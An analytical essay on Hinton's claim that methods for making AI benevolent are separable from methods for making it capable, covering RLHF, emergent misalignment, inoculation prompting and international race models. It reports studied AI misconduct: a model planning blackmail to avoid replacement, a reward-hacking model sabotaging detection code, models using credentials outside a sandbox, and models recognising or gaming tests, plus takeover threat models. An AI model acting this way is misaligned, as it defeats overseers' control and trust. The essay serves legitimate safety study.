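# Geoffrey Hinton's claim that making AI benevolent is separable from making it smart

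## What did Hinton claim in Shanghai?

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist whose work on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units, laid the groundwork for today's AI. Since July 2025 he has argued that the methods for making an AI benevolent are largely independent of the methods for making it more capable. If this separability claim holds, countries racing to build the most powerful AI could still share what they learn about keeping AI benevolent, because sharing it would not help a rival pull ahead.

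Hinton, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. According to the university's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026), he began advocating for AI safety in earnest in 2023, the year he left Google. He now sees his job as warning people about AI, especially the risk that it will take control once it is smarter than people.

Hinton uses "smart" to mean what AI researchers call capability, which is how well a system performs tasks such as writing code or persuading a voter. A highly capable system can use its skill for any purpose.

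Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and follow the values its makers intend. Hinton distrusts the word because people's values conflict. In an interview published by Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he compares aligning AI with human values to drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles. He uses "benevolence" to mean a disposition to care about people and not to want to take control from them. An AI that faithfully served the terrorist who made it would be aligned but not benevolent.

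A language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training that shapes both its conduct and its skills. Much of the practical work on behaviour happens in this stage. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward the model for the kind of answers people prefer.

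Hinton spoke at the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a yearly trade fair and diplomatic event in Shanghai. It was his first time speaking at a public event in China, according to Pandaily's *AI 'Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025*. The conference had more than 1,200 participants from over 30 countries and more than 800 exhibitors, according to zhangxinyue (2025), in *Shanghai Kicks Off 2025 WAIC, Spotlighting Innovation, Ethics, and International Collaboration*. China's premier, Li Qiang, gave the opening address and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai, as Geopolitechs (2025) reported. Hinton was therefore recommending shared research to hosts who were already promoting cooperation.

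Hinton made his case in Shanghai more than once. On 26 July he gave a keynote, "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?" The same day he spoke with Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, at the science plenary described in the Shanghai government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025). He also gave an interview to Yicai, a Chinese financial news service.

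### The argument

With some steps filled in from his other talks, the argument runs like this:

1. AI smarter than people is likely.
2. Such AI will seek survival and control, as means to whatever goals people give it.
3. People will not be able to switch it off, and they will not give AI up.
4. So developers must train AI not to want to take over.
5. Every government wants this.
6. The methods for doing it differ from the methods that make AI smart.
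7. So rival countries can share them.

Hinton expects AI to overtake people partly because digital networks can share what they learn. Copies of one network can each train on different data and then average what they have learned. A network with a trillion connection strengths can share trillions of bits this way, while a spoken sentence carries roughly 100. He gave these figures on 9 July 2025 in a conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson at AI for Good, a United Nations summit (Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*). In the same conversation, he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at about 20 percent, and said that all such numbers are gut feelings.

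The second step of Hinton's argument concerns subgoals. Someone who wants to travel from Switzerland to North America, for example, has the subgoal of getting to an airport. An AI agent, which acts in the world as well as answering questions, must be free to set its own subgoals to be useful. Hinton reasons that two subgoals, staying in existence and gaining more control, serve almost any goal. He named both in the keynote, which is quoted in Jin and Qian (2025), *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. An AI system doesn't need malice to pursue either one. Hinton said in 2026 that the systems' main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", as quoted in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

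Hinton's usual evidence is an experiment in which a model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and read fake emails showing that he was having an affair. The model planned to blackmail him. The testers had given it the means to do so, so the experiment is evidence that a model can act to preserve itself, but little evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary use.

Hinton told the Shanghai audience that people might be unable to switch off a dangerous superintelligent AI because it could talk whoever guarded the switch out of using it. Next to such an AI, he said, people would be like three-year-olds among adults. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), a podcast interview published two days before the speech, he also said that AI might by then be allocating work to data centres and could interfere with the switch itself. He thinks people won't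 give AI up because it is too useful in medicine, education and industry. A ban would also be hard to police, since an inspector would need access to all of a country's servers.

Hinton compares humanity to the owner of a tiger cub, who must either train the animal not to attack or get rid of it. He sees no way to get rid of AI, which leaves training. The comparison sets a low bar for benevolence, since the grown tiger will be able to kill its owner and only has to not want to. He set a similar bar on the podcast, where he explained "benevolent" as "not wanting to wipe out people".

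Hinton's other comparison, to a mother and her baby, sets a much more demanding goal. He says a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He was already using the example in December 2024, in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. He made it a design goal at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. Such an AI would care more about people than about itself. It could rewrite its own code but would keep its concern for people, much as most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off. It would also restrain malicious AIs, which people could not do unaided.

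Training an AI to be averse to seizing power is a more modest goal than giving it lasting devotion, and rivals might be able to share a method for the first long before anyone knows how to do the second. Hinton has no recipe for either. He suggests choosing training data more carefully, arguing that nobody would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, but he doubts this would solve the whole problem. The suggestion fits awkwardly with his claim that making AI benevolent is separable from making it smart, because the text that shapes a model's character also supplies its knowledge. He accepts that stricter selection would leave less data to learn from.

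Hinton reasons that governments, like people, cooperate where their interests coincide. No government wants to lose power to an AI, so he told Jin and Qian that a country would be very happy to share a good way of preventing it. He doesn't expect the same cooperation on cyberattacks, fake videos or autonomous weapons, because countries use these against one another.

Even a government that fears an AI takeover might keep a good safety method to itself if sharing it would also help a rival build more capable AI. Hinton's claim that the methods for making AI benevolent differ from those for making it smart is meant to rule out this unwanted help, known as capability spillover. Without that claim, there is still a weaker argument that countries should share because the common danger outweighs whatever advantage they give away.

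### How strongly he put it

Hinton defended roughly the weaker form of the claim earlier in July 2025. At AI for Good, he wanted the United States and China to collaborate on training AIs to be less likely to want to take over, and he called for international research institutes to work on benevolence. (Digital Watch mistakenly attributes that answer to Thompson.) He does not claim in the transcript that this work is independent of making AI smarter. On the One Decision podcast, he also argued for collaboration on the basis of shared interest, citing the Cold War as a precedent.

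In Shanghai, Hinton added a mild version of the technical claim. In the edited, translated transcript of the keynote, he says only that training AI to be good is "different from" training it to be smart. Because the phrase may not match his exact words, it would be unwise to rely on it heavily. It is also weak, because two kinds of training can differ and still overlap. Teaching someone to drive safely is different from teaching them to drive fast, but both involve many of the same skills.

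Hinton went somewhat further in his conversation with Zhou, but he also expressed more doubt. As zhangxinyue (2025) reported in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Multimodal Chatbots Are Already Conscious in Shanghai*, he proposed separate training techniques for intelligence and for kindness, with nations competing over the former and collaborating openly on the latter. But he was unsure whether a technique for kindness would keep working as AI became more intelligent. He compared this to Newton's laws, which work well at low speeds but fail near the speed of light, where physicists need Einstein's theory. "It may not be true," he said of the hypothesis he was raising, "but it's worth serious research." The report does not make clear whether he doubted that the techniques can be kept separate or that they will scale.

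By the end of the year Hinton sounded surer. In the interview with Zhao, published on 30 December 2025, he says that the issue of making AI not want to take control from people is "more or less independent" of making it smarter. The interview took place no later than 8 December, when Sun (2025) quoted from it. Hinton cites no experiment to support the stronger wording, and he says in the same interview that everyone, himself included, is guessing about things smarter than people.

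He returned to the claim in a public lecture in Hobart, Tasmania, which the City of Hobart's *Will Artificial Intelligence take over?* lists for 7 January 2026. According to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he believes the two areas of research are "largely independent". That phrase is the summariser's paraphrase, so it is good evidence that he repeated the idea, but not of his exact words. In the same lecture he estimated that 99 percent of AI research goes to making systems smarter and 1 percent to making them safer, and he wanted a more equal split. In making that estimate, he assumed that the two kinds of work can be told apart.

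On 29 January he spoke at Queen's University in Canada, which announced the event in *Living with Alien Beings*. A companion summary, Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), reports a narrower point, that a country can share research on benevolence without revealing its most capable models. This point is about secrecy, since a country could hide every detail of its own model and still share a technique that made someone else's model better.

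For a government to share a method for making AI benevolent safely, the method must be more than "different from" methods for making AI smart, but it need not be fully "independent" of them. Full independence would mean that advances in benevolence and advances in capability did nothing for each other. A government deciding whether to publish a method needs to worry only about whether a rival who learns it can use it to build more capable AI. The method would be just as safe to share even if smarter models made benevolence much easier to study.

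### How the sharing would work

Hinton proposes an international network of AI safety institutes. Several countries already have these institutes, which are usually public, test advanced AI and research its risks. In the interview with Zhao, he says each country's institute would get access to that country's smartest AI and test a technique for making the AI not want to take over. The researchers would then share the technique and their results with the other institutes, but not how the AI itself works.

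In Shanghai, Hinton told Jin and Qian that he recommended each country do its own research and share the results with everyone. Suppose a French institute found a set of training exercises that left a powerful model with no tendency to resist being shut down. It would send its partners a description of the exercises and the test results, but not the model's connection strengths, design or training data. A Korean institute could then run the same exercises on a Korean model and report back. No foreign researcher would have access to either model.

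The plan depends on access to the best model because, as the comparison with Newton suggests, techniques for making AI kind may fail as its intelligence rises. If so, the institute could learn little about the best model from a success on a small model or last year's. Companies or governments must therefore open their most closely guarded technology to outside researchers, at least to those of their own country.

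The procedure also needs a trustworthy test of whether an AI wants to take over, and Hinton has not supplied one. In Hobart, according to Stellar Moments, he described AI systems that detect when people are testing them and pretend to be less able than they are. A model that can hide its abilities from testers might also hide its aims. An institute could then report in good faith that a technique had worked when it had only taught the model to pass the test. Partner institutes could repeat the experiment on their own models, but they could not inspect the original model.

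Even with a perfect test, the institutes could control only part of what they reveal. They can remove details about the underlying model from a report, but if the technique itself makes AI more capable, they can't share it without helping others build more capable AI.

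## Are the methods for making AI benevolent independent of the methods for making it smart?

Hinton's phrase "more or less independent" could cover any of four claims:

1. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
2. Researchers can develop the two kinds of method apart from each other.
3. Telling a rival how to make AI benevolent does not help the rival make it smarter.
4. A method found on one country's model works on another country's.

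The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the claim about goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it the orthogonality thesis. He argued that a superintelligence could in principle care about nothing except calculating digits of pi. If Bostrom is right, nobody can count on AI becoming kind just because it becomes smart. But his thesis is about which minds are possible, not how to build them. Suppose the only known way to make a superintelligence benevolent also made models better at everything else. The orthogonality thesis would still be true, but a government that published the method would be helping its rivals build more capable AI.

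Bostrom argued in the same paper that agents with very different goals would tend to seek survival and resources, which is the reasoning behind Hinton's worry about subgoals. So an agent's behavior may depend on its intelligence even if its goals do not, since a smarter agent is better at noticing that power would be useful.

Hinton's proposal requires that laboratories be able to share methods for making AI benevolent without helping rivals make their AI smarter. The methods must also work on rivals' models, or there is little point in sharing them. Developing these methods separately from those for making AI smart would be convenient but isn't essential. A laboratory that could study benevolence only while training a model for skill could still publish what it learned about benevolence and keep the rest secret.

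### Safety research that made models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the obvious counterexample to the idea that methods for making AI benevolent can be shared safely. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017, partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In one demonstration, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements of which of two video clips looked better.

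Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked several of its answers to the same prompt, and a second model was trained to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. The resulting models were called InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of the version with 1.3 billion parameters (connection strengths) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

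RLHF taught InstructGPT little new about the world, and the model did worse on some standard language tests until the researchers mixed in some of the original training. RLHF mostly made skills the model already had easier to use. That would not reassure a government worried about a rival, because the rival wants usable skills. OpenAI published the method, and by 2023 the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba was using RLHF on its own chat models.

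Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He accepted that RLHF makes AI more useful and more profitable, but thought it had sped up progress only a little, because simple imitation of good answers worked nearly as well at the time and other developers would have turned to RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that safety researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study its harder failures, such as models that learn to fool the people judging them. This is a reasonable defence of doing the research, but it doesn't support the separability claim, since it treats the spillover into capabilities as small and worth accepting.

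RLHF may be an unusually bad case, because people judging an answer reward competence along with good conduct. A method aimed only at making AI averse to taking power might improve its skills less. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on whether good conduct can be separated from competence. It reduces the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning to one capability score per model. This score is the model's position along the direction in which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. The paper then compares the models' capability ranking with their rankings on various safety tests. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and −1 would mean reversed rankings, with the most capable model the least safe.

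| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| MACHIAVELLI (power score) | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −0.67 |

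For comparison, American students' maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two university entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. ETHICS scores were therefore about as closely correlated with capability as maths scores on the two exams are with each other. But more capable models did worse on tests of how models tend to behave, although scores on one of these tests, MACHIAVELLI, varied little between models.

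These results support Hinton's claim to some extent, because benevolence in his sense is a behavioral tendency and there does seem to be something to measure besides capability. But they don't show independence, since a negative correlation is still a correlation. They also don't show what happens when someone publishes a method, because the researchers compared finished models rather than the techniques that produced them. Ren and colleagues also warn against trusting intuitive distinctions between safety and capability without measuring them, and Hinton's distinction is intuitive.

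There is stronger evidence that the two kinds of training interfere with each other. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model then gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including dangerous medical advice and praise for Nazis. The original GPT-4o gave none. The same flawed code did not have this broad effect when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

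This is a problem for separate development. An institute could make a model benevolent, return it for more training in programming and find that the training had changed its character. It is less of a problem for disclosure, because the interference is the effect of skill training on conduct. A rival who learned how to prevent that effect would not necessarily learn how to make a model better at programming.

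### A remedy that fits in one sentence

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, found a similar kind of damage and a remedy that looks much like what Hinton wants countries to share. Its paper *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) is about reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for example by making a program exit with a success signal before the tests have run.

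The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding exercises, then trained it on real exercises that Anthropic used for its own products and knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to feign good values, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage work. When asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken that code 12 percent of the time. Ordinary RLHF made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

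Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied RLHF, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last, called inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 percent even though the model still cheated almost every time it could. This is probably because a model rewarded for forbidden behaviour learns to be the sort of system that does forbidden things, but if cheating is allowed, it learns only to cheat on coding exercises.

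The remedies differ in how much sharing them would help others make AI smarter. Stopping the cheating means writing better exercises and tests, which would also make models better at programming. More varied RLHF might make a model more useful, as the original RLHF did. An inoculation prompt is a sentence or two of plain language, so Anthropic could give it to a Chinese laboratory without revealing how Claude works.

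Even this remedy can make a model more capable. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 2 on programming answers that all cheated. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before the training. It had probably picked up correct syntax and the habit of following instructions from the bad examples, while learning less of the cheating. The researchers developed the method because good supervision is expensive, and it lets developers get more out of flawed training material. This helps anyone building a more capable model, though the benefit looks small compared with what RLHF did for GPT-3.

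The same research is the best evidence that such methods transfer. Wichers and colleagues reduced cheating in Qwen 2 and the French model Mixtral, and other bad habits in the American models Llama 3 and Gemma. In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training data that would otherwise have produced emergent misalignment. This sharply reduced the misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and they reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5. When they removed the line at test time, the models kept the narrow skill or habit from training without the general malice.

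The technique did not transfer automatically between models, though. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the bad behaviour before training. This worked for most of their models but failed on Qwen 2, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. For one model, changing the wording from "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the technique much less effective. A partner institute would need to adapt a shared technique and test it again, much as Hinton assumes.

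A more serious problem is that inoculation can hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" line. The model passed the usual tests but gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", an instruction that had no such effect on the original model. Training a model on answers it had written itself, which is closer to what Anthropic did, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In a different experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on its own false answers to trivia questions, and repeating the training instruction still produced misaligned answers about 12 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent after training on another model's answers. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably but did not help Qwen3-32B, so a refinement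 can fail to transfer even between two Chinese models.

### Choosing what a model reads

Hinton's own example of a benevolence method, selecting training data more carefully, is also easy to describe without revealing a model. An institute could publish a list of the kinds of text it removed and the results. The recipient would learn little about building a smarter system, and might even end up with a less capable one by removing the same kinds of text. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) points out that good and bad behaviour often occur in the same training examples, so removing the bad examples discards useful lessons and may leave only a small clean set.

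The removal would also have to be thorough. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions did not fall. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, almost 9 percent of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, insecure code making up only 5 percent of the data was enough to produce a hidden effect. These results support Hinton's view that data can change a model's behavior without making it noticeably less capable. They also suggest that a filter that removes most of the bad material might mainly make the damage harder to find.

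Hinton's comparison with a child suggests a less wasteful approach, which is to keep all the training material but change its order. He told Zhao that he wouldn't let a child read serial killers' diaries until the child had developed a strong moral sense. Developers usually do the opposite, training on a vast amount of text first and teaching good conduct afterwards. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation, misaligned answers became rare but did not quite disappear. They did not test Hinton's order, in which the good examples would come first.

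### Better conduct in a more capable model

The experiments so far mostly involve small models or deliberately bad training. Anthropic's commercial models offer a more realistic case. In November 2026 the company released Claude Mythos 5.2. In a test, it found 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). A Mozilla engineer said it had roughly doubled the results of its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, in searches for flaws in the Firefox browser. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic's previous generation, on tasks with checkable answers.

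Over roughly the same period, misconduct fell. Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment) and counted how often they used passwords or files from outside it. The older Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. So although Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to behave worse, a developer can improve capability and behavior at the same time.

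That supports Hinton's claim less than it may seem to. Anthropic trained the same model for skill and for conduct, and the figures don't show which part of the training reduced the misconduct or whether that part also improved the model's skill.

The low figure may also be partly due to the model's ability to recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Anthropic looked more narrowly for signs inside the model that suspicion of a test had shaped one of its choices. It found them in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, as cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimated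 how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

The percentages show one way in which benevolence and capability are hard to separate in practice, though they don't show that Mythos 5.2 was pretending to be good. More capable models tend to be better at noticing tests, so research that makes a model smarter also makes its benevolence harder to measure. Institutes would need to share better tests along with their training techniques and keep improving the tests as the models improved.

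### Loyalty in place of benevolence

A method can be useless for making AI smarter and still be dangerous to share, if the recipient can use it to instil other values. Most of the methods above have no particular values built in. Tan and colleagues, for example, trained a model on Spanish answers in capital letters. By changing one line in the training data, they could make the model write in Spanish without the capitals, or in English, often with them. A government could use the same technique to preserve a model's skill while suppressing its reluctance to inform on dissidents. RLHF and data selection are just as flexible, since someone has to decide which answers to reward and which texts to remove.

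Hinton told Zhao that a government in control of AI finds it very easy to suppress political dissent, and he said this of both the United States and China. He responds to the problem of conflicting values by asking only for an AI that doesn't want to take over.

This answers the objection that countries could never agree on what to instil, but it doesn't stop a recipient from adapting the method. An institute could reduce that risk by publishing training exercises that deal only with seizing power and resisting shutdown. A competent laboratory could still study how the exercises worked and write its own to instil obedience to the ruling party.

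The modest goal also permits behavior that the mother-and-baby comparison would rule out. An AI that cared about people as a mother cares about her child would presumably refuse to help persecute them, but one that merely had no wish to rule could serve a dictator faithfully. It might even help him take power over other countries. Hinton has not made clear whether an AI that seizes control on someone else's orders counts as one that wants to take over.

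## Would rival countries share what they learn?

Hinton bases his case for sharing on the rule that countries cooperate where their interests align and compete where they conflict. He told Zhao that countries have a common interest in preventing an AI takeover and in not letting AI make it easy to create new viruses. He lists cyberattacks, fake videos and autonomous weapons as areas where they compete.

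Governments' interests are usually more mixed than this. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants a terrorist to design a virus with AI. But testing whether a model could help with this requires specialist knowledge of biological weapons, and joint tests could leak that knowledge to a rival, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Yet in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. The two countries aim these weapons at each other, but each gains if the other doesn't start a nuclear war by mistake.

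### When sharing pays

Suppose a country has found a method that makes AI less inclined to take over. Sharing it with a rival benefits the country if the reduction in the risk of a takeover by the rival's AI, multiplied by the loss the country would expect from one, exceeds the harm from any AI capabilities the rival gains through the method.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a takeover would mean a loss of 100 on an arbitrary scale, and that the method would cut the chance of the rival's AI taking over from 10 percent to 6 percent. Sharing it would then reduce the expected loss by 4 percent of 100, or 4. The country should share the method if it would lose 1 from the spillover, but not if it would lose 5.

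On these numbers, Hinton's argument holds even if the methods for benevolence and capability aren't independent, as long as the loss from spillover is below 4. But it depends on the rival using the method. If there is only an even chance of that, the gain falls to 2.

Hinton's argument also depends on governments taking the danger seriously. He is surely right that no government wants AI to take over, but governments can still disagree about how likely that is. A government that thought the method would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.6 percent would gain only 0.4 by sharing it, so a spillover loss of 1 would be enough to deter it.

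*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that some officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It also argues that a race would encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. If so, the countries that most need a method for making AI benevolent would also be the least willing to share it.

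### Would safer AI make rivals race faster?

The example assumes that the rival carries on as before, only more safely. The rival might instead use the extra safety to take more risks, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Researchers call this risk compensation. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a case much like the one Hinton hopes for, in which researchers learn how to align many, though not all, AI systems with little loss of performance and tell every relevant company and government. The danger could still grow if developers respond by deploying systems they would otherwise have held back.

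In the invented example, the rival might respond to the method by deploying a more powerful model sooner. If the risk then falls only to 8 percent, sharing is worth 2 instead of 4. If it rises to 11 percent, sharing does harm even with no spillover.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a mathematical model of such a race between two states. Each state's technical knowledge grows over time, partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or it can deploy either the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike.

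Making a given version safer lowers the risk directly, but it also makes that version more tempting to deploy, which sometimes raises the total risk. Past a certain level of safety, every further improvement lowers the total risk. That level is lower for bitter enemies than for mild rivals, because bitter enemies will deploy the most powerful version even while it is dangerous, and then have nothing more reckless to switch to. Mild rivals hold back for longer, so a safety improvement may lead them to deploy it.

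The racing objection is therefore weaker for the most hostile pairs of countries, which are also the least likely to share. Even so, hostility never lowers the risk of disaster in the model, and often raises it. Spillover can sometimes lower the risk in the model. When enmity is high and the state that is behind is fairly capable, that state has a strong reason to cut corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up, though this may not reassure the leader.

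*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies instead of two states. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when a company's AI gets ahead of that research. Consistent with the objection, the companies are more inclined to race when the technology is less dangerous. But they are more inclined to hold back when safety research advances faster, perhaps because it then catches up sooner and they lose less by pausing. A shared method for making AI benevolent could have both effects, since it would make today's models less dangerous and other researchers could build on it. Which effect was stronger would depend on the method.

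Even without risk compensation, better safety work may achieve much less than slowing down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The 75 percent is assumed, not estimated, and comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance would fall to 53.6 percent. If they all followed a common limit on the share used for capability research, the transition would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1 percent. Hinton's proposal would improve safety research, but it does not include a limit on speed.

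Gan also finds that spillover can slow a race. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the extra danger its research created, so they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and Gan notes that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. A government that wants to lead would be unlikely to give up its lead to slow the race.

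The leading country might agree to share in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the country behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a deal can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side loses something by breaking it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power for peaceful purposes and checks that they are not diverting material to weapons. Hinton asks for nothing in return for a safety method. Requiring a promise of restraint would partly answer the racing objection, but countries would then have to negotiate arms control before sharing the method.

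### Locks for an enemy's bombs

Hinton has several times pointed to cooperation between Washington and Moscow as a precedent. In Shanghai he compared his proposed network to their work against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*, a report from the Russian state broadcaster RT. He also mentioned the International Space Station to Zhao. Neither is a close match, because neither required one country to make the other's most dangerous technology safer. The superpowers opposed the spread of nuclear weapons partly to stay among the few countries that had them, and on the space station they pooled money and skills.

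In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with its rival, the Soviet Union. These locks stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation, typically by requiring a secret code. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied the episode in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), and Bucknall and colleagues draw two conditions for success from his work: both countries could see the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without giving away sensitive information about their weapons.

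Ding contrasts the Soviet case with those of China in the 1990s and Pakistan in the early 2000s, when the United States withheld comparable help. The United States had an interest in the security of those countries' weapons too. But a modern lock is part of the warhead's design, so an engineer who explains how to fit one may also have to explain how the warhead works. Written instructions may not be enough, and if engineers from both countries work side by side, they can learn things their governments didn't mean to share.

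This supports Hinton's view that a country will sometimes help an enemy for its own protection, without asking for anything back. It also supports his emphasis on separability, since the United States was more willing to share a lock that it could explain apart from the bomb. Inoculation prompting resembles the early locks because it can be explained in a sentence or two, while a method that depended on the details of a company's training exercises would be more like the later locks.

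The comparison fails when it comes to testing. An engineer can check that a lock stays shut without the code, but nobody has an equally good test of whether an AI wants to take over. A government that received a method for preventing this would therefore find it harder to tell whether the method worked.

### Which research could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues looked at four areas of research in which cooperation was emerging or had prominent advocates. For each area, they assessed the risk that cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival in particular, expose secrets, or give a rival an opening for sabotage or misuse.

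| Area of research | General advance in capabilities | Help to a rival | Exposure of secrets | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI, such as how much computing a developer used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software for safety research | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
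| Evaluations: tests of what models can do and how safe they are | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The researchers conclude that verification and protocols are the more suitable areas, though they don't tell countries to avoid the other two. Their list leaves out methods for aligning AI, but they don't claim it is complete, so the omission doesn't mean they oppose sharing those methods. They name RLHF as a safety technique that also improved performance. They suggest that a state could share a technique that reliably made AI less likely to copy and improve itself without human approval, if it lowered the risk worldwide and revealed nothing sensitive. This is close to Hinton's proposal, but he claims that making AI benevolent is separable from making it smart, whereas the researchers treat separability as a condition for sharing.

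Protocols score well largely because they contain what everyone already knows. A new method for making AI benevolent would be valuable because rivals didn't know it, so sharing it could not be safe for the same reason. Hinton's plan does reduce the last two dangers, since each institute would work only on its own country's model, but the method itself could still help a rival.

The tests could help a rival too. Testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. An institute that described its tests in full might reveal a similar trick. It could reduce this risk by sharing its tests of a model's inclinations but not its methods for measuring dangerous skills.

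Another weakness in the plan is that partners would have to take one another's results on trust. Verification might help, and researchers are working on ways to prove that an auditor reported a test accurately without opening the model to outsiders. Rivals who built such a tool together might worry that one of them had hidden a flaw in it to fake good results. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing the tool in public and paying people to find flaws.

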